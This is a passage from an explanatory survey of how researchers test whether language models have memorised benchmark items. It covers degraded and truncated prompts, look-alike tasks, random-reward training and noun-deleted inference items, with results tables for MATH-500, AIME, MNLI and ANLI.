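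Qwen3-30B often wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it. It got the answer right 93% of the time when that version was correct, but only 28% of the time when the version contained mistakes or left out something important. Telling the model to remove the noise first raised its overall accuracy from 43% to 66%, and showing it one worked example raised accuracy to 79%. An instruction cannot give a model a memory it lacks, so most of this gain probably came from better text recovery. However, GSM8K is public, and Zhuo and colleagues had no unseen problems to compare it with.

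Noise breaks words into unfamiliar tokens, but this alone is unlikely to explain a steep decay curve in a large model. When Zhuo and colleagues fed problems to Qwen3-32B one character at a time, without noise, its accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. The accuracy of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

Models clearly do recover damaged text, but they should also be able to do this on tasks they have never seen. Sendyka and colleagues acknowledge that their models corrected errors well in the new tasks too. Recovery alone therefore does not easily explain why accuracy fell so much less on the old tasks, unless their wording was easier to restore. It might have been, because a model that has read a famous problem many times can predict its wording better than that of a new one. But in that case the model is using its memory of the problem, which is question recall.

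### Look-alike tasks

Sendyka and colleagues tested the text-recovery explanation with tasks they wrote to resemble famous ones. One describes an array made by joining two sorted arrays of sizes m and n, and the model must determine which of the two has more elements. The task has the same variables, limits and running time as the famous task of finding the median of two sorted arrays, but needs a different program. All the models solved the intact version.

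After Sendyka and colleagues damaged the text, none of the five models solved the real task. Three answered the median problem, which resembles it, and two wrote unrelated programs. Tests with other look-alikes gave similar results. The researchers conclude that accuracy on damaged tasks does not come mostly from error correction.

The conclusion is too strong, because a careful reader guessing the original from heavily damaged text would also consider how common each candidate is. Suppose the surviving fragments fit the look-alike ten times better than the famous problem, but the famous problem appears a thousand times more often. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of the famous problem, so guessing it is the right decision. A model that was excellent at text recovery would therefore make the same "mistake" as one that matches patterns carelessly.

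The experiment does support the claim that the models have learned the famous problem and default to it when the text is unclear. This helps explain the high scores on the old tasks, where the famous problem was always the right guess. On the new tasks, the same default would usually produce a wrong answer.

The outcome depends on which words survive. If the noise destroys the phrase "has more elements", nothing in the remaining text distinguishes the look-alike from the median problem. An experimenter could instead damage everything except that phrase. If a model still answered the median problem, it would be ignoring readable evidence, so good text recovery would not explain its answer.

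Another look-alike comes closer to this, because Sendyka and colleagues did not damage it. It gives two arrays, without saying that they are sorted, and asks for the median of each. All five models wrote code that finds a single median of two sorted arrays. The request was legible, but the models answered a different one, which fits the description of eager pattern matching well. However, the text contains an unfinished sentence about the running time, so a model might have treated it as a faulty copy of the original. This is also only one task, and the same models had no trouble with the intact version of the other look-alike.

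### Measuring what people can do

Claims that people can no longer recognise a task need a human baseline, but Sendyka and colleagues had only their four researchers' estimates. They considered a full trial impractical, partly because participants would remember a task from one version to the next.

An experiment on obfuscated code avoided that problem. Obfuscated code is code that someone has deliberately made hard to read without changing what it does. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, had 50 computer science undergraduates predict the output of 12 short functions each, in Python or JavaScript. No student saw the same function in more than one version. The 600 answers covered five versions:

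| Version of the code | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% |
| Variables renamed with uninformative names | 38.7% |
| Variables renamed with misleading names | 38.0% |
| Order of execution disguised | 34.2% |
| Uninformative names and disguised order | 31.1% |

The rows are neatly ordered, but chance could have produced a good part of the decline. With around 120 answers per version, the 9.4-point gap between the top and bottom rows is only about one and a half times its standard error.

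Students got about 60% of the answers wrong even on the original, unobfuscated code, although they could presumably read every line. Being able to read a task is different from being able to solve it, and a survey that asks people what they could understand measures only whether they could read it.

This baseline does not transfer directly to noisy text, because obfuscated code still contains everything needed to find the answer, which makes it rewritten rather than degraded. But it does let us compare people and models on identical tasks. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same functions to seven small models. The best, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason, fell from 63.8% on the original code to 56.2% on the hardest version. It lost about 12% of its accuracy, while the students lost about 23%.

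Sendyka and colleagues treat a model as suspicious if it outperforms people on nearly unreadable input. Here the model was already well ahead on the original code, and being better at tracing programs would explain its lead on both. Memory may have helped, since the functions come from a public benchmark, but the result can be explained without it. The old-versus-new comparison avoids this ambiguity because it compares a model with itself.

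### When damage raises accuracy

Degrading the input does not always lower accuracy at first. In Le and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B scored 15.6% on the original functions and 23.4% after they replaced the variable names with uninformative ones. The most experienced students also improved, from 40.5% on the original code to 55.6% with misleading names. Le and colleagues suggest that changing the names discourages superficial pattern matching and makes a solver follow the logic. The student result is shaky, since only 15 of the 50 students had at least a year of Python and only 11 had a year of JavaScript.

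Noise can also make text easier to process. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words at eleven levels, from none to a space between every pair of letters. In their main task, a model received two versions of a long document and had to list the lines missing from one of them. When the documents were records of changes to computer code, a few inserted spaces raised the scores of Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Code is full of long names such as "getUserByEmailAndPassword", and Tong and colleagues think the spaces broke these into more manageable pieces. When they split unbroken runs of characters only after the first character, scores kept rising as they split more runs.

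With contracts and maths problems, scores fell to their lowest point at moderate levels of damage, then partly recovered as the spacing approached its maximum. Tong and colleagues say this happens because models can read whole words or single letters but have trouble with an irregular mixture. Only three of the eight model variants they tested clearly showed the fall and recovery in both document-comparison tasks.

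These results suggest that one number is a poor summary of a decay curve. A curve that falls and rises again can pass the half-loss mark more than once, and an experiment that stops at moderate noise would miss the recovery. Small gains from mild noise could also offset small losses in an average. The average fall of 5% on Sendyka and colleagues' old tasks, for example, could combine gains on some tasks with losses on others.

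A rise in score may also come from the grading. For example, if a grader runs only the last block of code in an answer, a model's score can go up when noise makes it write one block instead of several, even though it solves no more tasks. The score can also fall, even though the model solves no fewer tasks, if noise makes it abandon the required format.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the old-versus-new comparison on models released after early 2025. The closest study, *Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2025), is by the same research group, and its models are no newer. It used 20 old LeetCode tasks, 20 from March 2025 and 22 that the researchers wrote themselves. They added typing errors or replaced words with synonyms, then measured how similar in structure the resulting program was to the one the model wrote for the intact task. A similarity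 of 1 means identical structure.

Programs for the old tasks changed least. On the new LeetCode tasks, similarity fell below 0.5 only after half of the prompt was damaged, compared with 10% on the tasks that the researchers wrote themselves. The models could not have seen either of these two sets, so memory of particular tasks cannot explain the difference. Paleyes and colleagues point out that the new LeetCode tasks still look like standard coding exercises. A model familiar with such exercises could guess much of the missing text or reuse a typical program.

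The comparison has limits. The researchers' own tasks are open-ended, and even without damage, the programs for them had a similarity of only about 0.7 between attempts. Similar structure also does not mean that a program is correct. Paleyes and colleagues add that most modern models solve almost 100% of the old tasks when the tasks are intact, far above the 61% in the earlier experiment. If strict test cases or formatting problems lowered the 61% figure, they probably affected the decay curves too.

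Researchers have tested more recent models with noise, but without an old-versus-new comparison. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied mild changes such as typing errors and extra spaces to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 78.6% to 75.4% for Claude 4.5 Opus and from 74.0% to 68.4% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrasing slightly raised the scores of several open models.

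Tong and colleagues also inserted spaces into 500 single problems from GSM8K. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed close to their maximum accuracy at every level, even with a space between every pair of letters, while Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy fell at intermediate levels and then recovered. The spaces left every letter and digit in order, so the ability to recover the original text is enough to explain the flat curves. Memory of a public benchmark would also produce flat curves, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations because it included no unseen problems.

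As models get better at restoring damaged text, a flat curve becomes weaker evidence of memorisation, and a control set of unseen tasks becomes more important. The tasks from March 2025 can no longer serve as that control for current models, which may well have trained on them. But an experimenter could damage them again, along with new tasks of equal difficulty, and give both sets to models trained before and after March 2025. Better text recovery should flatten both curves in the later models. If the curve for the 2025 tasks flattened much more, exposure to those tasks would be the likely cause.

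## Cutting a question short

Sendyka and colleagues scored only the answers to their damaged tasks, so they could not tell whether a model had first restored the question. A partial-prompt test shows whether the model does this. The experimenter gives the model the beginning of a problem, lets it continue the text, and checks both whether it writes the missing part and whether it reaches the right answer.

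### How the test works

Wu and colleagues ran the test on six sets of maths problems, in these steps:

1. Keep the first 40%, 60% or 80% of the problem and delete the rest.
2. Give the model this fragment as plain text, without the markers of a chat format, so that it continues the problem instead of replying to a user.
3. Have the model choose the most probable token at every step, which makes the result repeatable.
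4. Compare the continuation with the deleted text.
5. Check whether the continuation also contains the recorded answer.

In step 4, an exact match means the model wrote the deleted text word for word. ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's text and the deleted text, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the two texts. If the texts are equally long, the score is the number of words in the sequence divided by the number of words in either text.

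Suppose the deleted text is "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power", and a model writes 2^36 instead of 2^24. Eight of the nine words match, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.89, but the answer to the problem changes from 7 to 8. A model can therefore get a high score by reproducing the phrasing of a maths problem, even if it gets a number wrong that changes the answer.

### What the models restored

The table gives Wu and colleagues' results on MATH-500. "Base" marks a model that has had no further training for conversation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba specialised in maths, is also a base model.

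| Model | Solved from the full question | Solved from the first 60% | Restored the rest exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 53.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 30.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 74.0% | 49.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.0% | 24.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.6% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

Given only the first 40% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored the rest exactly for 39.2% of the problems. The control was the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a set of 100 problems newer than the Qwen2.5 models. Given the first 60% of each of those questions, the model restored none exactly and answered 2.0% correctly.

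The restoration figures are much better evidence than the answers. Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the complete problems in this set-up, so its 2.4% on the cut ones can't show what it had memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7% of the complete LiveMathBench problems, so its score could drop by at most 7 percentage points. The conversational version of Llama3.1-8B is a fairer comparison for the answers. It solved 43.6% of the complete MATH-500 problems and 15.0% of the cut ones, keeping about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters.

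The prompt format also makes a large difference. When Wu and colleagues put the same fragments into Alibaba's official chat format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% of them, down from 53.6% without it. An experimenter who tested only the chat format would have seen much less evidence of contamination.

### Restoring a question and knowing its answer

In another MATH-500 problem, as in the 2^24 problem, a model recalled the question and may then have calculated the answer. Given "Suppose a and b are different prime numbers greater than", Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored the rest of the question, which asks for the number of divisors of a(2a + b) − 2a² + ab. It then simplified the expression to 2ab and correctly counted eight divisors. Nothing in the fragment hints at the expression, so it must have come from memory, but the answer follows from the steps the model wrote down.

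A problem from AIME 2024, a US school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, looks different. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given a question about how many triples of non-negative whole numbers a, b and c meet certain conditions, cut off before the conditions were stated. The model restored both conditions, including the number 6,000,000, and proposed a Python program to try the possible values. It then wrote "output" and the correct answer, 601. But no program ran, because the model could only produce text. Trying the values would have meant checking tens of thousands of combinations, so the answer almost certainly came from memory, as the missing conditions did.

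A model can also memorise a question without being able to answer it. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2024 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 17 of the 30 problems but answered only four correctly, the same number as when it was given the complete problems.

The MATH-500 results are more compatible with stored answers. If the model had solved the questions it restored at its usual rate of 72.2%, those questions would have brought its score to about 39%, but it scored 53.6%. Stored answers could explain the difference, but the restored questions may also have been easier than average, or the model may have restored some questions in slightly different words. Making the model answer directly, without written reasoning, would help to distinguish these explanations, since Lan and colleagues found that written reasoning can hide contamination completely.

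### Why this mattered for random rewards

These results became important because of a puzzle in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards that make some of its responses more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

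Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already memorised much of MATH-500, so training only had to bring out what it had memorised. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They also attribute much of the apparent improvement to the chat format, as the untrained model scored 50.6% with it and 72.2% without it. Adapting to the format could therefore add more than 20 points without the model learning any new maths.

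Contamination can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the partial-prompt test on Operation, a set of reasoning puzzles from the benchmark KOR-Bench. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama3.1-8B restored any puzzle exactly. Random rewards still raised Qwen's accuracy on these puzzles from 27.2% to 53.6%, and the accuracy of Llama's conversational version from 60.4% to 69.2%. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found gains on synthetic arithmetic problems. One OLMo 2 checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average, although four of the eight runs produced most of the gain.

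The partial-prompt results support the narrower conclusion that a higher MATH-500 score is poor evidence that a Qwen2.5 model has improved at maths, whatever caused the rise.

### Short remainders are easy to guess

A partial-prompt test assumes that a model would not produce the missing text unless it had trained on it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that this assumption is reasonable for long, complex text but may not be for short or simple text. In an experiment in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), OLMo 2 32B completed Wikipedia passages and reproduced unseen ten-token endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data.

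Early results on maths suggested that models can sometimes guess the end of a problem they haven't seen. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored five of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on more models and called it "high-precision", meaning that it should rarely flag a clean benchmark. As a check, they ran it on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Given the first 80% of each question, the four models restored between 12% and 23% of the questions exactly, and the Llama model did about as well as the Qwen models. Tu and colleagues reasonably concluded that Qwen has no general talent for completing questions, but the results also suggest that the last fifth of a short question is often easy to guess.

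In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often such guesses succeed. The audit covered seven open models: two conversational Qwen2.5 models, two Qwen3 models, one Olmo 3 model and two R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math models further. Anand treated a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75 as a sign of memorisation, or a "flag". The table shows the share of MATH-500 problems flagged for each of four models after a cut at 60%.

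| Words left to restore | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 17.4% | 15.7% | 11.8% |
| 9–14 | 162 | 22.8% | 8.0% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| 15–24 | 105 | 16.2% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the seven models, 49% to 73% of the flags came from remainders of eight words or fewer. A cut at 60% leaves a remainder this short in 36% of MATH-500 problems, and a cut at 80% does so in 73%.

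Length may also explain some low scores. MinervaMath is an older public benchmark, yet when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for only one of 272. The missing text is about twice as long as in MATH-500, with a median of 22 words instead of 11. The low score may mean that the model had not memorised MinervaMath, or just that it had more text to reproduce.

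Models also reproduce short stretches from memory more reliably than long ones, so the pattern in the table does not prove that the flags on short remainders are false. If a model has a 95% chance of reproducing each successive word from memory, it will restore five words without error 77% of the time but 30 words only 21% of the time. To find out how many flags are false, an experimenter needs problems that the models cannot have memorised.

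### False positives and "Find m + n"

Anand tested seven models on the 30 problems from AIME 2025 and the 30 from AIME 2026, which is newer than all the models. After cuts at 40% and 60%, no model restored any problem exactly. After a cut at 80%, models restored the problem exactly in 8.6% of the 420 combinations of model and problem. With the ROUGE-L threshold, the false-positive rate was 2.1% for cuts at 60% and 13.1% for cuts at 80%.

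Three of the models might have seen AIME 2025 in training, and similar versions of some of its problems were online before the competition. But the exact-match rate at 80% was still 6.2% on AIME 2026 alone.

AIME's rules help explain these matches. Answers must be whole numbers, so when the natural answer is a fraction m/n, the required answer is usually m + n. For example, a 55-word problem about a probability might end with "can be written as m/n, where m and n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m + n." The first 80% would stop at "m/n", leaving eleven words of standard phrasing. Anand notes that sometimes the entire remainder is "Find m + n".

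A model that knows the style of the competition can restore this ending without having seen the problem. It can also work out the answer, because the fragment still contains everything needed to find the fraction. Premise 1 of the general argument is therefore false, because the cut has not removed the answer. A cut at 60% would remove eleven more words, probably including some of the conditions that determine the probability. An exact match would then be much harder to explain without memorisation.

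Stock phrases are a smaller part of the problem on MATH-500. "Express your answer as a common fraction" appears 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training data, so models must have learned it. To measure the effect, Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. If a continuation matched its own problem's ending no better than it matched the closest of these others, shared phrasing could explain the flag. That was true of only 21% of the 384 flags at the 60% cut. Anand had preregistered a prediction of at least 30%.

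The ending of a problem can also be predictable from the text before it. Almost anyone would complete "A train travels 180 miles in 3 hours. What is its average speed in miles" with "per hour". Comparing the continuation with the endings of other problems cannot detect this predictability, because few of them end the same way.

### Comparing a model with other families

If an ending follows from the text before it, models from other developers should be able to write it too. Anand therefore divided the seven models into four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, R1-Distill and Olmo 3) and compared their continuations of the same fragment. After this calibration, Anand kept a flag only if the median ROUGE-L score of the models from other families was below 0.5.

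| Share of problem kept | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all flags | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after calibration | Olmo-3-7B, all flags | Olmo-3-7B, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.0% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 22.6% | 11.4% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 18.2% | 1.8% |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number of flags almost tripled as the fragment grew, but the number that survived calibration barely changed. Most of the extra flags were on endings other models could also write. After calibration, 3.6% to 6.4% of the problems stayed flagged for the smaller Qwen2.5 model, and 0.2% to 3.4% for the other five models. So the Qwen2.5 models seem to remember part of MATH-500 that the others don't.

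However, calibration cannot show that a benchmark is clean. MATH is public, and several developers may have trained on the same problems. If most models have memorised an ending, calibration classes it as predictable and removes the flag.

The choice of families makes this more likely. Of the five models in the comparison group for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two were Qwen3 models and two were DeepSeek's versions of Qwen2.5-Math. Only Olmo 3 had no connection to Alibaba. If the four related models have memorised some of the same text as Qwen2.5, the 11.4% is an underestimate. Adding unrelated models, such as Llama and Gemma, would strengthen the comparison.

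Anand's results do not overturn those of Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' main figure of 54.6% comes from exact matches at a 60% cut, where Anand found no false positives. AIME problems are usually longer than those in MATH-500, so the true false-positive rate on MATH-500 may be above zero. But the five models outside the Qwen2.5 family exactly restored only 1.2% to 3.0% of the MATH-500 problems. Even if all of those were lucky guesses, guessing would explain very little of the 54.6%.

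### What the test misses

A low score is harder to interpret, because further training can remove a model's ability to restore a question. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which restored 54.6% of MATH-500, but the distilled model restored only 2.6%. It may still benefit from whatever Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from the benchmark without being able to recite the problems. Anand considers this result consistent with a false negative but not proof of one.

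Wu and colleagues' results for Qwen3 support the same conclusion. Qwen3-14B-Base restored the missing text in 43.6% of the problems, while Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba trained further for conversation, did so in 7.4%. The two versions solved the same share of complete problems. The further training may have erased the memorised text or made the model less likely to continue a fragment. Either way, someone who tested only the conversational version would have missed most of the evidence of contamination in its base model.

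This also matters for Anand's audit, because all seven of its models had received such training. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct restored the missing text exactly for 8.8% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 21.2% for its base version. Anand plans to add base models.

A model may also have seen a problem in training without memorising enough of it for the test to detect. Anand searched OLMo 2's training data for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough, and found them for 183 of 346 problems, typically three times. The training data of its successor, Olmo 3, is not searchable, so Anand used the older data as a stand-in. The test flagged Olmo 3 on only one of 28 problems whose words appeared in a large collection of web text, and on 16 of 163 whose words appeared in neither that collection nor OLMo 2's data. The flags therefore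 seem to reflect predictable endings more than exposure. The evidence is weak, because 28 problems is a small sample and Olmo 3's developers had removed copies of MATH from the later stages of training.

Tu and colleagues add that the test can miss paraphrased copies of a problem because it scores the wording. For these reasons, Anand treats a negative result as weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. For positive results, the audit recommends exact matches, cuts at 60% or earlier, and remainders of at least 15 words. At a 60% cut, the 15-word minimum would exclude about two-thirds of MATH-500.

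The false-positive rates are also less certain than they look, because the 36 exact matches at the 80% cut came from only 60 problems, and one problem with an easy ending could supply up to seven of them. The audit covers only maths, where the phrasing is unusually regular, so the rates may differ in other subjects. It also could not measure how often the test misses a problem that a model definitely trained on. Anand suggests measuring this with OLMo 2, whose entire training data can be searched.

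## Removing word classes: memorisation or shortcuts

A model that restores the missing half of a competition problem has very probably seen that problem. Many benchmarks can't provide such evidence, because the model only has to choose one of a few labels. In natural language inference, for example, it answers "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, and otherwise "contradiction" or "neutral". BERT still scored about twice chance accuracy on this task with every noun deleted. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether large language models can do this too, and whether shortcuts or memory of the test items would explain it.

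### MNLI and ANLI

Either explanation is plausible for MNLI, which is old, public and full of cues. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) took MNLI's premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English. For each premise, a crowd worker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. In one premise, taken from a phone call, the speaker says that someone else noticed something and that it was really funny. One of the hypotheses is "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all."

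The correct label is contradiction, and the two negations make that a good guess even without the premise. When Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the hypotheses, it labelled 53.9% of MNLI correctly, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset built to remove such cues. Each writer saw a passage and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that a strong model would get wrong. Other people then checked the label. One passage distinguishes melee weapons, which are for hand-to-hand combat, from ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." This contradicts the passage without using a negation, and the model wrongly answered "entailment". A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 62% on MNLI but 29% to 33%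 on the three rounds of ANLI, which is no better than chance. ANLI is also harder because its premises are longer and it requires more reasoning about numbers and outside facts.

Deleting the nouns often leaves little from which to infer the label. In 2021, Talman and colleagues listed noun-less MNLI pairs that BERT still labelled correctly. One pair, labelled entailment, has the premise "The, or Where the?" and the hypothesis "The of saving." Another has the premise "To be sure, not all are." and the hypothesis "Every single is a." A careful reader could work out that these conflict, so deleting the nouns does not always remove the answer.

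### How much the models retained

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested four models with downloadable weights and four that they could reach only through a provider. They asked each model for a one-word answer, and measured retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after the damage:

retention = 100 × (accuracy on damaged items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

With three labels, chance is 33.3%. Suppose a model scores 89.3% on intact items, which is 56.0 points above chance. A retention of 70% means that it keeps 39.2 of those points on the damaged items, so it scores about 72.5%. A retention of zero means that it scores at chance.

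The formula accounts for differences in models' accuracy on intact items. Olmo 3 7B scored 51.4% on intact ANLI items, so it could lose only 18 points before reaching chance. The table gives percentage retention for the six models whose answer scores were available. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI | No nouns, ANLI | Shuffled words, MNLI | Shuffled words, ANLI | No premise, MNLI | No premise, ANLI |
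|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 32 | 18 | 17 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 | 26 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 | 29 | 33 |

With nouns removed, Mistral Large 3 retained 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that learned the task from labelled examples, retained 72% on MNLI and 24% on ANLI. Across all the systems that answered directly, the range was 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, retained about the same percentage on both benchmarks.

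RoBERTa shows the same contrast even though it could not have memorised the test answers, since it was trained on MNLI's training pairs and not on its test items. Larger models usually memorise more, but Olmo 3 32B retained only two points more on MNLI than the 7B version.

When the premise was missing, three of the models (Muse Glimmer, GPT-4o and DeepSeek) retained more of their performance on ANLI than on MNLI. For these three, cues in the hypothesis alone can't explain why removing nouns hurts their performance so much less on MNLI.

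### Correcting for a default answer

Accuracy can also fall because damaged input pushes a model towards a default answer, even if the model can still partly tell the items apart. When nouns were removed from MNLI items, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of them.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this with centred accuracy. For each kind of damage, they averaged the model's score for each label over all items, subtracted that average from the label's score on each item, and took the label with the highest result as the model's answer. Suppose a model's average scores are 0.80 for "neutral", 0.10 for "contradiction" and 0.10 for "entailment", and on one pair it gives these labels 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Its raw answer is "neutral", but its corrected answer is "contradiction", which scored 0.25 above its average while the other two scored below theirs.

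The correction raises DeepSeek's retention on MNLI from 22% to 49%. It also affects the worked example above, which uses Olmo 3 32B's published figures. The 89.3% in that example is raw accuracy, but the 70% retention is based on centred accuracy, which fell from 90.8% to 73.3%. Raw accuracy fell from 89.3% to 69.8%, so its retention is about 65%.

Centring does not use the correct answers, but it works best when the labels are about equally common, as they are in MNLI and ANLI. On a test where most correct answers are "yes", it could remove a sensible preference for "yes". It also requires the model's answer scores, which were not available for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, so their retention may be higher than the raw figures.

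### What each explanation predicts

Memorisation and shortcuts lead to different expectations about which items should withstand damage:

| Comparison | If memory explains retention | If shortcuts explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Items found in the training data, against other items | Found items lose less | No difference |
| Items solvable from the hypothesis alone, against other items | No difference | Solvable items lose less |
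| The same items after the cue words are deleted | No difference | Solvable items lose their advantage |
| New items with MNLI's cues, against new items without them | No difference, as both are unseen | Items with cues lose less |

A model could use both memorisation and shortcuts. These comparisons test which one accounts for most of the performance a model retains on a benchmark, but they cannot show how it answered any single item.

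### Searching the training data

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, like Anand, used OLMo 2's pre-training data as a stand-in for Olmo 3's. They searched it for 13-word sequences from each item. They found matches for the premises of 72% of items in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% in MNLI. Among longer hypotheses, they found matches for only 18 of 448 in MNLI and 18 of 719 in ANLI.

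So models retained less on the benchmark with more of its text in the training data. This is weak evidence against memorisation. ANLI took its early premises from Wikipedia, so a match may only mean that the model trained on Wikipedia. A matching premise also doesn't show that the model saw the hypothesis or the label.

Next, they compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they had not. Four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage gave 80 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in seven of them, and chance alone would produce about four. Those seven differences went in both directions, and the average difference over all 80 was less than one point. Comparing items whose hypotheses were in the data would be more relevant, but there were too few of them.

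The search also missed reformatted or paraphrased copies, and it did not cover later stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the model's second stage included 5 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of labelled datasets rewritten as instructions. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers had removed the training, validation and test items of evaluation benchmarks from Flan for OLMo 2. That would keep MNLI out of the data only if it was one of those benchmarks.

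If labelled pairs from MNLI's training set did get through, a model could have learned the crowd workers' habits from them without seeing any test items. Evidence for shortcuts would then still be compatible with exposure to the benchmark's training set, though not with recall of its test answers.

Text recovery can easily be mistaken for memorisation. In another check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. On tasks with two sentences, the model found the exact word 43–70% of the time, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and the model did about as well on ANLI as on MNLI.

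### Cues in the hypothesis

To find MNLI items with cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses from MNLI's training set. It labelled 54.3% of the test items correctly. They called these items easy and the rest hard, then compared how much accuracy each language model lost on the two groups.

Three of the four downloadable models lost fewer points on easy items than on hard ones when the input was degraded. With nouns removed, the difference was 7.5 points for Olmo 3 32B, 4.0 for Olmo 3 7B and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B. With the words shuffled, it was 10.2 and 6.7 points for the two Olmo models. With the premise removed, it was 18.1 and 17.0 points, but a gap here is almost guaranteed by the definition of easy items, which are those a classifier could label without the premise.

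The pattern reversed when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only nouns and verbs, which removed function words such as "not" and "no". The three models now lost between 2.3 and 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones. We would have no reason to expect this reversal if the models had memorised particular items. Nor would we expect it if the easy items were just easier in general, because they should then withstand both kinds of damage better.

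Part of this can be explained without shortcuts, though. Deleting "no" from "No one noticed" removes a cue but also changes the sentence's meaning, so even a perfect reader would make mistakes, and more of them on items with many negations. Conversely, in the noun-less pair with "not all are" and "Every single is a", the remaining function words support a legitimate inference. The reversal shows that these models depend on function words for the easy items, but not that they always use them improperly.

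Results for the other models were much less clear. With nouns removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items, the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on shortcuts. DeepSeek showed a reliable advantage for easy items only when the premise was missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed none. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested these hosted models on at most 2,000 MNLI items, so they could have missed small effects, but this doesn't explain GPT-4o's result.

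The hosted models may rely on cues the classifier could not detect, such as words the two sentences share. Earlier evidence for this is mixed. In 2022, Talman and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa could judge if two sentences mean the same thing. In 76% of the noun-less pairs it judged correctly, the sentences still contained words that paraphrase each other. But the 2021 experiments on MNLI showed no clear relation between shared words and BERT's accuracy. Because the hosted models' training data are unknown, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis do not rule out that these models memorised MNLI.

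### Items that no model had seen

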